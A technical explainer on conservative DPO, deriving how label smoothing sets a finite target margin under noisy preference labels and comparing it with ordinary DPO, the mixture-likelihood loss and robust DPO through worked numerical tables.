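# Conservative DPO under noisy preference labels

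## Preference tuning, wrong labels and decline late in training

Conservative DPO is a method for training a language model on human preferences when some of the preference labels are wrong. It changes the training target in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit the change to Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the DPO paper. People hope the method will stop the model from learning annotators' mistakes and keep its response quality from declining late in training. These problems can have separate causes, so correcting for wrong labels may not prevent the decline.

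DPO itself is still in use. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert names Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, all from the second half of 2025, as models trained with DPO or a closely related method. He thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one.

### Two routes to one objective

Each preference pair in the training data consists of a prompt and two responses. An annotator, who may be a person or, often now, another language model, has marked one response as better. The chosen response is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. Training normally starts from a model already fine-tuned on good answers, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model. For a given prompt, π₀(y) is the probability of response y under the reference model, and π(y) is its probability under the model being trained.

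To learn from comparisons one needs an assumption about how annotators choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, supposes that every response has a hidden score r(y), its reward, and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

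Developers want a model whose responses earn high reward, but not at any price. A learned reward is reliable only for text like the text it came from, and a model under unlimited pressure can collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. So the usual objective charges for distance from the reference model:

maximise (average reward of the model's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses produced by the model in training. It is zero when π and π₀ are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from π₀.

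The older method for optimising this objective dates back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, by minimising −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) over the labelled pairs. Then the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains the language model to increase the score minus the KL penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, applies the penalty to every token, with the stated aim of limiting over-optimisation of the reward model. Besides the model being trained, this method needs the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts the reward still to come from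 a half-written response. The PPO runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) start the value model from the reward model and fix the KL coefficient at 0.05, or at 0.0325 for larger reward models, because a weaker penalty worked better with them.

DPO reaches for the same objective without the reward model and without sampling. Rafailov and colleagues begin by solving the maximisation on paper. After division by −β, the task is to minimise the average, over the model's own responses, of

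log( π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ).

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z, repairs that. The average then equals the KL divergence between π and the repaired distribution, minus log Z, and π has no influence on log Z. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions are identical, so the best model is

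πᵣ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

that is, the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. Nobody can compute Z, a sum over every possible response. Solving for the reward, however, gives

r(y) = β log(πᵣ(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z,

and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The Z terms cancel. What remains depends on probabilities that anyone with the two models can look up:

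h = log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)), and z = βh.

Here h is the margin and z is the scaled margin. The implied preference probability, σ(z), is the probability the model assigns to the chosen response being better, and the DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(z). Terminology varies between papers, and Im and Li (2025) call z the "reward margin" in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*

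### A worked pair

The table follows an invented preference pair through a hypothetical training run with β = 0.1. Under the reference model, the chosen response has log-probability −46 and the rejected one −42, so the rejected response is more likely when training begins.

| Moment | log π(y⁺) | log π(y⁻) | h | z | σ(z) | Loss | 1 − σ(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −46 | −42 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
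| Early | −45 | −44 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| Later | −48 | −54 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| Much later | −60 | −106 | 50 | 5.0 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

In the early row, h is 3 because the chosen response gains 1 and the rejected one loses 2. The implied preference probability is already above one half, but the model would still produce the rejected response about 2.7 times as often as the chosen one. This is because the margin measures change from the reference model, which favoured the rejected response. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) bases an objection on such cases. If the reference model favours the rejected response, DPO can reach a low loss while the trained model still favours that response, so the equivalence of DPO and RLHF depends on an assumption that the derivation doesn't state.

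Between the early and the later row, the chosen response becomes less likely, but the loss still falls because the rejected response becomes less likely faster. Both responses are now less likely than they were at the start, so the probability they lost has gone to responses outside the pair, which the annotator did not judge. Lambert shows this in a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin widened as the log-probability of the chosen responses drifted down.

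The last column gives the absolute slope of the loss, which determines how strongly the pair affects the model's parameters. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that this weight is one half for every pair at the start of training and shrinks continuously as the margin grows. For large z it is close to e^(−z), which is small but never zero. By the bottom row, training has shifted the odds between the two responses by a factor of e^50, roughly 5 × 10²¹, and increasing z further would still lower the loss, so no finite margin minimises the loss on this pair.

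A larger β slows the model's movement away from the reference model but doesn't cap it. Reaching σ(z) = 0.99 takes a scaled margin of about 4.6, which means a margin h of 46 at β = 0.1 or 9.2 at β = 0.5. Beyond that point, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The original objective explicitly penalized distance from the reference model. In the DPO loss, that penalty remains only through the way β enters the formula, and it restrains the model as intended only if σ(z) settles at the true preference probability.

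With repeated labels, the DPO margin would settle at a finite value. Suppose a hundred annotators compare the same two responses and eighty prefer y⁺. The average loss is then −0.8 log σ(z) − 0.2 log σ(−z), which has its minimum at σ(z) = 0.8, or h ≈ 13.9 at β = 0.1. Any larger margin raises the loss. But preference datasets usually hold one label per pair, so the recorded preference is unanimous, and training treats a narrow preference the same as an overwhelming one. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise states that ordinary DPO uses the direction of a preference and not its strength.

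In a real dataset, thousands of pairs share the model's parameters, so disagreement among similar pairs can limit their margins. The size of this effect depends on the model's flexibility. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, study a linear approximation in which DPO becomes ordinary logistic regression. They show that if some change to the parameters satisfies every label in the dataset, the direction of the update converges as training continues, but its length keeps growing because doubling the update would double every margin and lower the loss further. A model with billions of parameters may well be able to satisfy every label in a preference dataset, including the wrong ones. However, the result assumes that training continues indefinitely, and developers usually stop after one or a few passes through the data.

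### Reversed labels and close calls

The numbers in the table would be the same if the annotator had clicked the wrong response, and training would then have pushed the better answer down to −106.

Chowdhury and colleagues use the standard model of such errors, the flip model. The annotator has a preference, and with probability ε the recorded label is its opposite. Flips occur independently across pairs, and ε is the same for every pair. It is below one half, because at one half the labels would carry no information, and above one half reversing every label would make them more accurate overall. They assume in their theory that the learner knows ε, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

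A reversed label is different from a label that favours the response with the lower reward. Bradley-Terry already allows for the latter. Suppose two responses are close, so that annotators prefer the higher-reward one 60% of the time. In 1,000 comparisons, 400 go to the lower-reward response and nobody has made a mistake: the count is information about how close the responses are. Now let ε be 0.1. Flips change 60 of the 600 records in one direction and 40 of the 400 in the other, and the count for the lower-reward response moves from 400 to 420. For a clear case, where annotators favour the higher-reward response 99% of the time, the same error rate moves the count from 10 to 108. In general, a preference probability p turns into

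(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

In the Bradley-Terry model, the share of labels that favor the lower-reward response falls toward zero as the reward gap widens. Random flips at rate ε keep that share from falling below ε. Flips therefore barely change the share when two responses have similar rewards, and do their damage when one response is clearly better.

Papers often use "noise" for both flipped labels and Bradley-Terry randomness. Im and Li model the two separately. One model flips labels at rate ε, and the other draws each label according to the reward gap divided by a constant ω, so a larger ω brings every label closer to a coin toss. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a reason to treat Bradley-Terry randomness as the milder problem. It derives an upper bound on the reward achievable with a given number of comparisons, and the bound is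 the same whether the labels always favour the higher reward or follow Bradley-Terry. Its construction scores each response by the share of comparisons it wins, and chance results average out over enough comparisons. Flips at a constant rate would also average out in a scheme that only ranks responses, because the better response still wins more often when ε is below one half. But DPO also fits probabilities, which flips distort.

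Im and Li cite estimates that annotators err more than 25% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic.

### What "unstable late in training" can mean

When people call DPO unstable late in training, they may mean that the model memorises wrong labels, that its margins grow without limit, or that it over-optimises, meaning its responses get worse while the training objective keeps improving.

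The gradient weight explains why models tend to memorise wrong labels late in training. If the model has learned the general pattern in the data and correctly labelled pairs of some type have reached z = 2, their weight has fallen to 0.12. A similar pair with a reversed label then sits near z = −2 and has a weight of about 0.88, more than seven times as much. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to concentrate on pairs that the model orders wrongly, and found that a version without the weighting could make the model degenerate. But the formula cannot distinguish a wrong model from a wrong label. In experiments with GPT-2, a small early language model, Sasaki and Sato tracked the weight that each of 1,000 pairs accumulated. The top tenth of pairs held about 11% of the total at first and 40–44% after 1,000 passes through the data. This is only suggestive, because a pair can be hard without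 being mislabelled and 1,000 passes is far beyond ordinary practice.

Memorisation is measured by held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs with trustworthy labels on which the margin is positive. Accuracy on the training pairs is unsuitable because a model that has memorised every error scores 100% there. Errors in the test labels also distort the result. At ε = 0.2, a model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would appear to score 74%. The DPO experiments in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) avoid this by corrupting 20% or 40% of the training pairs, through flips and mismatched responses, while leaving the test data clean. They record accuracy at the final checkpoint and the area under the accuracy curve over the whole run. A large area with low final accuracy would suggest that the model learned the pattern and then lost it.

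Margins can grow even when every label is correct, because the standard DPO loss on a pair with a single label keeps falling as the margin widens. One way to track this growth is to follow the mean of h or z over a fixed set of pairs during training. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) does this with the untuned model as the reference, so zero means no change in the preference gap. Another way to track how the model changes is to estimate its KL divergence from the reference model by sampling responses from the model in training and averaging their log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues did this every 100 steps in an experiment on film reviews. The two measures can disagree because the margin depends only on the two responses in a pair, while the KL divergence covers everything the model might write. For example, if both responses lose the same amount of log-probability, h stays the same even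 though the model has changed. Neither measures harm, since the model must change to learn anything from preferences.

Over-optimisation is the sense of decline that matters most to users. Aouad and colleagues define it as a regime in which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward, where the proxy is the imperfect stand-in that training optimises. In a PPO-style pipeline, the proxy is the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model, so that true reward was known by construction, and plotted true reward against the KL divergence from the initial model. DPO has no separate reward model to serve as the proxy, so Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one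 in the dataset. This win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

Judging output quality is expensive and imperfect. In the human study for the original DPO paper, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67–70% of the comparisons involving DPO, depending on the prompt, about as often as people agreed with one another (65%). Training metrics cost less to obtain but are a poor substitute. In the 2024 experiments, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied preferences was strongly related to win rates. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) uses the term "reward hacking" only for runs in which margins and accuracy climb without a matching improvement in the model. A metric can also worsen while the model improves. During the supervised stage of InstructGPT, validation loss began to worsen after one pass through the data, but further passes still raised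 human ratings.

Wrong labels are one of several possible causes of a late fall in quality. Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight fall in 2023 and left open whether it was over-optimisation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that DPO did worse on the full dataset than on 100,000 samples and suggests, without testing it, that the cause was overfitting to the training prompts. Over-optimisation can also occur without wrong labels. The clearest case is the gold-model experiments of 2022, where the gold score declined past a certain distance from the initial model even though the labels always favoured the response with the higher gold score. Those experiments optimised against a separate reward model, so it is unclear how far the result applies to DPO.

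## The conservative loss and its finite target

Eric Mitchell described conservative DPO in a 2023 note titled *A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO*. As Chowdhury and colleagues present it, the method starts from the flip model with error rate ε. If one label in ten is wrong, a label justifies at most 90% confidence when nothing else is known about the pair. Ordinary DPO nevertheless lowers its loss by pushing the implied preference probability σ(z) towards 1, while conservative DPO aims for 1 − ε.

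It does this by mixing two copies of the DPO loss. With L(z) = −log σ(z) for the ordinary loss on a pair, the conservative loss is

(1 − ε)·L(z) + ε·L(−z).

The first term is the DPO loss with the label as recorded, and the second is the same loss with the label reversed. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary DPO. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the conservative loss as an option, set through the `label_smoothing` argument, which takes the assumed error rate ε, between 0 and 0.5. The default in the 2024 version is 0.

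### Ordinary DPO plus a linear term

The mixture simplifies. The logistic function satisfies σ(−z) = e^(−z) · σ(z), and taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

L(−z) = L(z) + z.

Reversing a label therefore adds exactly z to the loss. Substituting this into the mixture gives

(1 − ε)·L(z) + ε·(L(z) + z) = L(z) + εz.

The conservative DPO loss is the ordinary DPO loss plus εβh, where h is the unscaled margin. At ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this term adds 0.01 to the loss for each unit of h. The ordinary loss falls more and more slowly as the margin grows, while the added term keeps rising at the same rate, so beyond some point widening the margin increases the total loss.

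The slope of the loss shows where that point lies. The slope of L(z) is σ(z) − 1, which equals −σ(−z), and the linear term adds ε to it. The weight of a pair in the parameter update is therefore

σ(−z) − ε, or equivalently (1 − ε) − σ(z).

Chowdhury and colleagues state in a lemma that, at every margin, the conservative weight is the DPO weight minus ε. The weight multiplies the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. While σ(z) is below 1 − ε, the weight is positive and training widens the margin. The weight is zero at σ(z) = 1 − ε and negative above it, where training narrows the margin again. Only one margin gives a weight of zero, because the slope of the loss increases with z. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives the same account in terms of a general target,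 with DPO updating the model until the implied probability reaches 1 and conservative DPO updating it until that probability matches the softened label.

The next table uses the invented pair from the first section, with β = 0.1 and now ε = 0.1, and adds a row at the target.

| h | z | σ(z) | DPO loss | εz | Conservative loss | DPO weight | Conservative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
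| 3 | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.554 | 0.030 | 0.584 | 0.426 | 0.326 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.100 | 0.413 | 0.269 | 0.169 |
| 22.0 | 2.20 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.220 | 0.325 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.0067 | −0.093 |

At h = 50, ordinary DPO would still widen the margin very slowly, while conservative DPO would narrow it with a weight about 14 times as large. This correction is still weak, because its weight never goes below −ε, here −0.1, whereas a pair that the model orders against its label can have a weight close to 0.9. Pairs share parameters, so the update from a few badly ordered pairs can outweigh the correction on a pair that has overshot the target. The target is the resting point for a pair considered alone, and in a real run individual margins can end up on either side of it.

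The conservative loss also has a minimum above zero, which it reaches at the target. At ε = 0.1 this minimum is 0.325, the entropy of a label that is wrong one time in ten. The rest of the loss is the KL divergence between the softened label and the model's prediction, an interpretation that *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* also gives. At ε = 0.4 the minimum is 0.673, barely below the 0.693 at which every run starts. The loss curve should therefore be nearly flat, and someone comparing it with an ordinary DPO curve would wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing.

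### How far the target lets the model move

Solving σ(z) = 1 − ε for the scaled margin gives z = log((1 − ε)/ε), and dividing by β gives h.

| ε | Target σ(z) | Target z | h at β = 0.1 | h at β = 0.5 | Shift in odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 29.4 | 5.9 | 6.1 × 10¹² |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 22.0 | 4.4 | 3.5 × 10⁹ |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 58 |

The last column is e^h, the factor by which training changes the odds between the two responses. At an assumed error rate of 10%, conservative DPO still changes those odds by a factor of 3.5 billion. The method is conservative about σ(z), the confidence in the label, but how much the odds must change to reach that confidence depends on β.

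In ordinary DPO with one label per pair, a larger β slows the growth of h without stopping it. Under the conservative loss, β also affects the value at which h stops growing, and doubling β halves that value. Two runs with the same ε but different values of β therefore have different targets for h, so the assumed error rate alone gives little indication of how far the model will end up from its starting point.

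A target can also be too small to make the model favor the chosen response. In the invented pair, the reference model gives the rejected response a lead of 4 in log-probability. With ε = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the target h is 4.1, which makes the chosen response about 6% more likely than the rejected one. Raising β to 0.5 lowers the target to 0.8, and the trained model would still produce the rejected response about 24 times as often as the chosen one, even with the conservative loss at its minimum.

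A toy experiment in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* shows something similar with 100 possible actions and a linear reward. The training data cluster around the 20th and 70th actions. The experimenters drew 500,000 examples, paired them, labelled the pairs with the Bradley-Terry model and trained a reward with each loss. They computed each policy by reweighting the data distribution with the exponential of the learned reward. The conservative loss fitted the data accurately, but its most probable action stayed in a low-reward region where the data had a peak. Ordinary DPO, which exaggerates preferences, put its probability on high-reward actions, so it did better under greedy decoding, which takes the most probable output. The experiment used uncorrupted soft labels that can differ between pairs, not one fixed ε, so it doesn't test conservative DPO as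 a remedy for noise. It does show that a loss can fit preference probabilities accurately and still produce poor outputs. The paper suggests that the conservative loss may work well as regularisation when labels are highly confident, at around 0.95, but that near 0.5 it causes unnecessary updates because it forces the two likelihoods into balance.

### The noise model alone gives no finite target

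It is tempting to think that the finite target follows from admitting that labels may be wrong. It doesn't. Chowdhury and colleagues begin with the loss that the flip model implies directly, the mixture-likelihood loss. If the model's own preference probability is σ(z), then a recorded label agrees with the pair's ordering in the data with probability (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z), and the mixture-likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

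−log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

They then apply Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Moving the logarithm inside the sum gives

−(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z),

which is the conservative loss. It is an upper bound on the mixture-likelihood loss, and the gap between them matters most at large margins. With ε = 0.1, both losses start at 0.693. At z = 5 the mixture-likelihood loss is 0.111 and the conservative loss 0.507. As z goes to infinity, the first levels off at 0.105 and the second grows without limit.

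For a pair with a single label, the mixture-likelihood loss keeps falling as the margin widens, just as the DPO loss does. This is because the flip model already accounts for labeling errors, so the recorded label is most probable when the model is completely certain of the underlying preference. The finite target comes from the approximation. Someone who wants margins to stop growing may welcome it, but it adds a preference for moderate margins to the assumption about annotators.

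### Label smoothing

Conservative DPO uses label smoothing, which researchers applied to classifiers well before DPO existed. A classifier normally learns from hard targets, 1 for the recorded class and 0 for every other. Smoothing moves some of that probability to the other classes, so the loss no longer keeps falling as the model becomes more certain. A preference pair is a classification problem with two classes, "first response better" and "second response better", and moving ε of the probability to the other class gives Mitchell's loss exactly. The usual convention for classifiers is different, which can cause mistakes. It spreads the smoothing value evenly over all the classes, including the recorded one. With two classes, a smoothing value of 0.1 therefore means a target of 0.95, which corresponds to ε = 0.05 in conservative DPO.

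Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, cite Müller et al. (2019) for the finding that suitable smoothing can improve generalisation, and later work for findings that it can mitigate label noise and prevent a reward model from overfitting. They also say that people usually set the amount of smoothing by rule of thumb, with little theory to guide them. Their own analysis is useful here because it does not need annotator errors and treats each label as a fair draw from the true preference probability.

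Suppose that 90% of annotators would prefer y⁺, but the dataset records only one annotator's answer, as a 1 or a 0, and training treats it as the true preference. This label is right on average, but its mean squared error is 0.09. Softening it by 0.1 turns the 1 into 0.9 and the 0 into 0.1. The average label is now 0.82, which is too low, but the label varies less, and its mean squared error falls to 0.064. The gradient of the loss depends on the annotator's answer only through the label, so smoothing has the same effect on the gradient. Huang and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. The gradient is unbiased without smoothing, while smoothing of one half removes its variance by turning every label into 0.5, which carries no information.

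For squared error, they find that the best amount of smoothing is 2p(1 − p), where p is the true preference probability. This is 0.18 at p = 0.9, 0.48 at p = 0.6, and zero when the preference is certain. They tested the idea in logistic regression on simulated data, with 20 to 500 dimensions and 50 to 1,000 training examples, again with no deliberate flips. Smoothing each label by the smaller of p and 1 − p gave a lower average test loss than no smoothing. The test favors the method somewhat, because the method uses the true p, which nobody knows for real preference data, and is compared only with no smoothing, not with one fixed value for every pair.

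So smoothing can help even when every annotator has answered correctly. An improvement under conservative DPO is weak evidence that the data contained wrong labels, and even weaker evidence that the chosen ε was the true error rate.

Softening helps only when a pair has few labels, because more labels reduce variance but not bias. In the example with p = 0.9 and smoothing of 0.1, the raw and softened averages have about equal error at five labels per pair. At ten, the raw average has the lower error (0.009 against 0.012), and the difference grows with more labels because the raw average approaches 0.9 while the softened one approaches 0.82.

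### One label and many

Flips complicate this because they make repeated labels converge on the wrong value, even without smoothing. If a thousand annotators label a pair whose correct label is certain, and the error rate is 10%, about 900 of the recorded labels will favour the better response. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* that ordinary DPO settles where σ(z) equals the share of labels favouring that response after flipping, which is 0.90 here. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, state the same optimum as the margin z = log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the share of observed labels in favour. For q = 0.9, z is 2.20, or h = 22.0 at β = 0.1.

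Those are the same numbers as the conservative target at ε = 0.1. Random label errors in a large dataset give ordinary DPO the same target that conservative DPO sets deliberately. If the label is correct with probability 1 − ε, the average DPO loss over recorded labels is (1 − ε)L(z) + εL(−z), which equals L(z) + εz, where the linear term εz comes entirely from the noise.

When conservative DPO trains on the same thousand labels, it softens each of them again. Of the 900 correct ones, each contributes a target of 0.9, and each of the 100 reversed ones contributes 0.1. The average is

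0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Huang and colleagues prove a formula for the minimum of a smoothed loss that gives the same result. A label share q and smoothing α lead to q + α − 2qα, which is 0.82 for q = 0.9 and α = 0.1. Smoothing has the same average effect as deliberately reversing labels. Flipping a further 10% of the noisy dataset's labels at random, with a fresh draw each time a pair comes up, is on average equivalent to training with the conservative loss. Two rounds of flipping at 10% leave 18% of the labels wrong.

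The next table shows the calculation for three clean preferences, with a true error rate of 10% and ε set correctly to 0.1. The margins assume β = 0.1.

| Clean preference | σ(z) under DPO | σ(z) under conservative DPO | h for the clean preference | h under DPO | h under conservative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 | no limit | 22.0 | 15.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.756 | 22.0 | 15.2 | 11.3 |
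| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.564 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

Flipping and smoothing each multiply the preference probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.8 here, so together they leave 64% of it. At ε = 0.4 they would leave 4%, and a certain preference would come out as 0.52. A response that most annotators truly prefer still has a positive margin in every case, but the shrinkage distorts how strongly the model prefers it. Switching from DPO to conservative DPO has about the same effect as raising β by 25% for the close pair in the last row and by 45% for the certain pair.

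When each pair has only one label, ordinary DPO has no finite target, so the margin can keep growing. Conservative DPO has a target probability of 0.9 for the response labelled as preferred, even if the label is wrong and that response is worse. A model flexible enough to fit each pair separately would reach h = 22.0 in the right direction on nine pairs in ten and h = 22.0 in the wrong direction on the rest. It would memorise the same wrong labels in the training data as under ordinary DPO, but with smaller margins.

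Smoothing does not pick out the mistakes because it subtracts the same amount from every pair's weight. In the earlier example, a reversed label at z = −2 had about seven times the weight of a correctly labelled pair at z = 2 under ordinary DPO. Conservative DPO subtracts 0.1 from both weights, which leaves 0.781 and 0.019. The ratio rises to about 41, so the reversed label gains influence relative to the correct one. The conservative loss also keeps the heavy weighting of badly ordered pairs that Wang and colleagues blame for overfitting in ordinary DPO, since the weight of a very badly ordered pair approaches 1 − ε instead of 1.

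Real datasets fall between these two cases because most pairs have a single label, but the model also learns from similar pairs. Early in training, the model mostly learns patterns shared by many pairs, so the many-label calculation applies better, and smoothing shrinks preferences that noise has already shrunk. If training continues long enough for the model to fit individual pairs, the single-label case applies better, and the finite target limits how large each pair's margin can grow. The balance between the two in a given run has to be determined empirically, and probably varies with model size and the number of passes through the data.

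### A regulariser, not an estimator of clean preferences

An estimator of clean preferences should recover them when there is enough data and the assumed error rate is correct. Both conditions hold in the table above, yet conservative DPO does not recover the clean preferences. Chowdhury and colleagues formalize this objection by showing that the average of the conservative loss over random flips is not the DPO loss on clean labels. When the clean preference is certain, the average is L(z) + 2ε(1 − ε)z. At ε = 0.1, the coefficient of the linear term is 0.18, compared with 0.1 for ordinary DPO on the same noisy labels. To undo the noise, a loss would have to subtract a linear term, as their robust DPO does.

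Knowing the true error rate doesn't help either. Suppose it is 10% and a developer can choose any ε between zero and one half. With many labels per pair, σ(z) is closest to the clean preference at ε = 0, which is ordinary DPO, and increasing ε moves it further away. The same is true at an error rate of 5% or 40%, so no value of ε corrects for label errors in this setting, even though the method defines ε as an error rate.

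Given a good estimate of the preference probability for each pair, the conservative loss will fit that estimate, so none of this is a defect in the loss function itself. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) uses the loss in this spirit, setting the smoothing for each pair from how often a search procedure visited each option. A constant 1 − ε is not an estimate for any particular pair, since it gives an obvious preference and a near tie the same target when each has one label.

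A constant ε limits the model's confidence, as weight decay or early stopping does in other models. It adds some bias but makes margins vary less with noise in individual labels, and it gives each single-label pair a point beyond which widening the margin no longer lowers its loss. If ε is treated as a regularizer, the right value is the one that gives the best model on held-out data. That value depends on β, because ε and β together fix the target margin, and it may be well above or below the share of labels that annotators got wrong. Tuning ε would therefore be useful even if that share were known.

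## Losses that undo the noise instead of softening the labels

A correction for wrong labels should teach the model the preferences annotators would have recorded without errors. When labels flip at random, DPO and conservative DPO both learn preference probabilities that are too close to one half, but if the flip rate ε is known, the clean preferences can be recovered from the labels. The mixture-likelihood loss does this by including the flips in the model's prediction. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues propose, changes the loss so that the effects of the flips cancel on average.

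### Building the errors into the prediction

The mixture-likelihood loss is

−log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

Researchers assumed a constant flip rate in reward learning several years before DPO. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of all random answers are right, so this amounts to a flip rate ε of 5%. They wanted a constant error rate because people still make mistakes when the difference in reward is extreme. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that Christiano and colleagues never explained the 10% figure, and estimates the rate from data by cross-validation instead. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences,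 flips the answers of its simulated teachers at a constant rate to make them more realistic.

This loss has no finite minimum on a pair with a single label, so it can't prevent overfitting by itself. To limit overfitting, Christiano and colleagues held out a fraction 1/e of the data (about 37%) for each reward predictor and tuned a penalty on large parameters until the validation loss was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

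The gradient shows how the loss handles a suspicious label. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the recorded label is right, given the model's current prediction, is

(1 − ε)σ(z) / [(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

The pair's weight in the update is this probability minus σ(z). Training therefore works like DPO with a soft target that changes as the model learns, whereas conservative DPO fixes the target at 1 − ε. The Jensen gap between the two losses equals the KL divergence between the fixed probabilities (1 − ε and ε) and the updated ones. With ε = 0.1 and z = 5, the updated probability that the label is right is 99.9%, and the gap is 0.395.

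At ε = 0.1 and z = −5, the updated probability is 5.7% and the weight is 0.05, compared with 0.99 under DPO. The weight peaks at 0.5 near z = −1.1, then shrinks towards zero as the model assigns the label a lower probability. No pair can add more than −log ε to the loss, which is 2.30 here.

This helps when the label is wrong but does harm when the model is wrong. Every pair starts at z = 0 with the same weight of 0.4. But if similar, mislabelled pairs push a correctly labelled one to z = −5, its label has little effect on training from then on, and the model may never recover.

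### Cancelling the flips in the loss

Robust DPO follows from a single requirement. Let R(z) be the loss on a recorded label, and take a pair whose correct ordering has scaled margin z. A correct label contributes R(z) and a reversed one R(−z), and their average should equal the DPO loss on the correct label:

(1 − ε)·R(z) + ε·R(−z) = L(z).

The same has to hold with the two responses swapped:

(1 − ε)·R(−z) + ε·R(z) = L(−z).

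Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, eliminates R(−z). The factor left in front of R(z) is (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε, so

R(z) = [(1 − ε)·L(z) − ε·L(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Chowdhury and colleagues reach the same formula through log-odds. Because label flips change the log-odds of a preference, the researchers construct an unnormalised score, σ(z)^(1−ε) / σ(−z)^ε, whose log-odds match those of the clean preference. The loss is the negative logarithm of that score, divided by 1 − 2ε.

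Where conservative DPO adds a share of the reversed-label loss, robust DPO subtracts it. Since L(−z) = L(z) + z, the formula simplifies to

R(z) = L(z) − kz, where k = ε/(1 − 2ε).

This makes the central claim easy to prove. A correct label contributes L(z) − kz. A reversed one contributes L(−z) + kz, which is L(z) + z + kz. Weighting these by 1 − ε and ε gives an average of

L(z) + [ε − (1 − 2ε)k]·z = L(z),

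because k makes the bracket zero. The average over random flips is therefore the clean DPO loss at every margin. It follows that with many labels per pair and the right ε, robust DPO settles at the clean preference. So does the mixture-likelihood loss.

The subtraction only works if the second term uses the reversed label. *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to a form of DPO that scores responses segment by segment. As printed, the paper's formula for flipped preferences has the same loss in both terms, so it equals the uncorrected loss.

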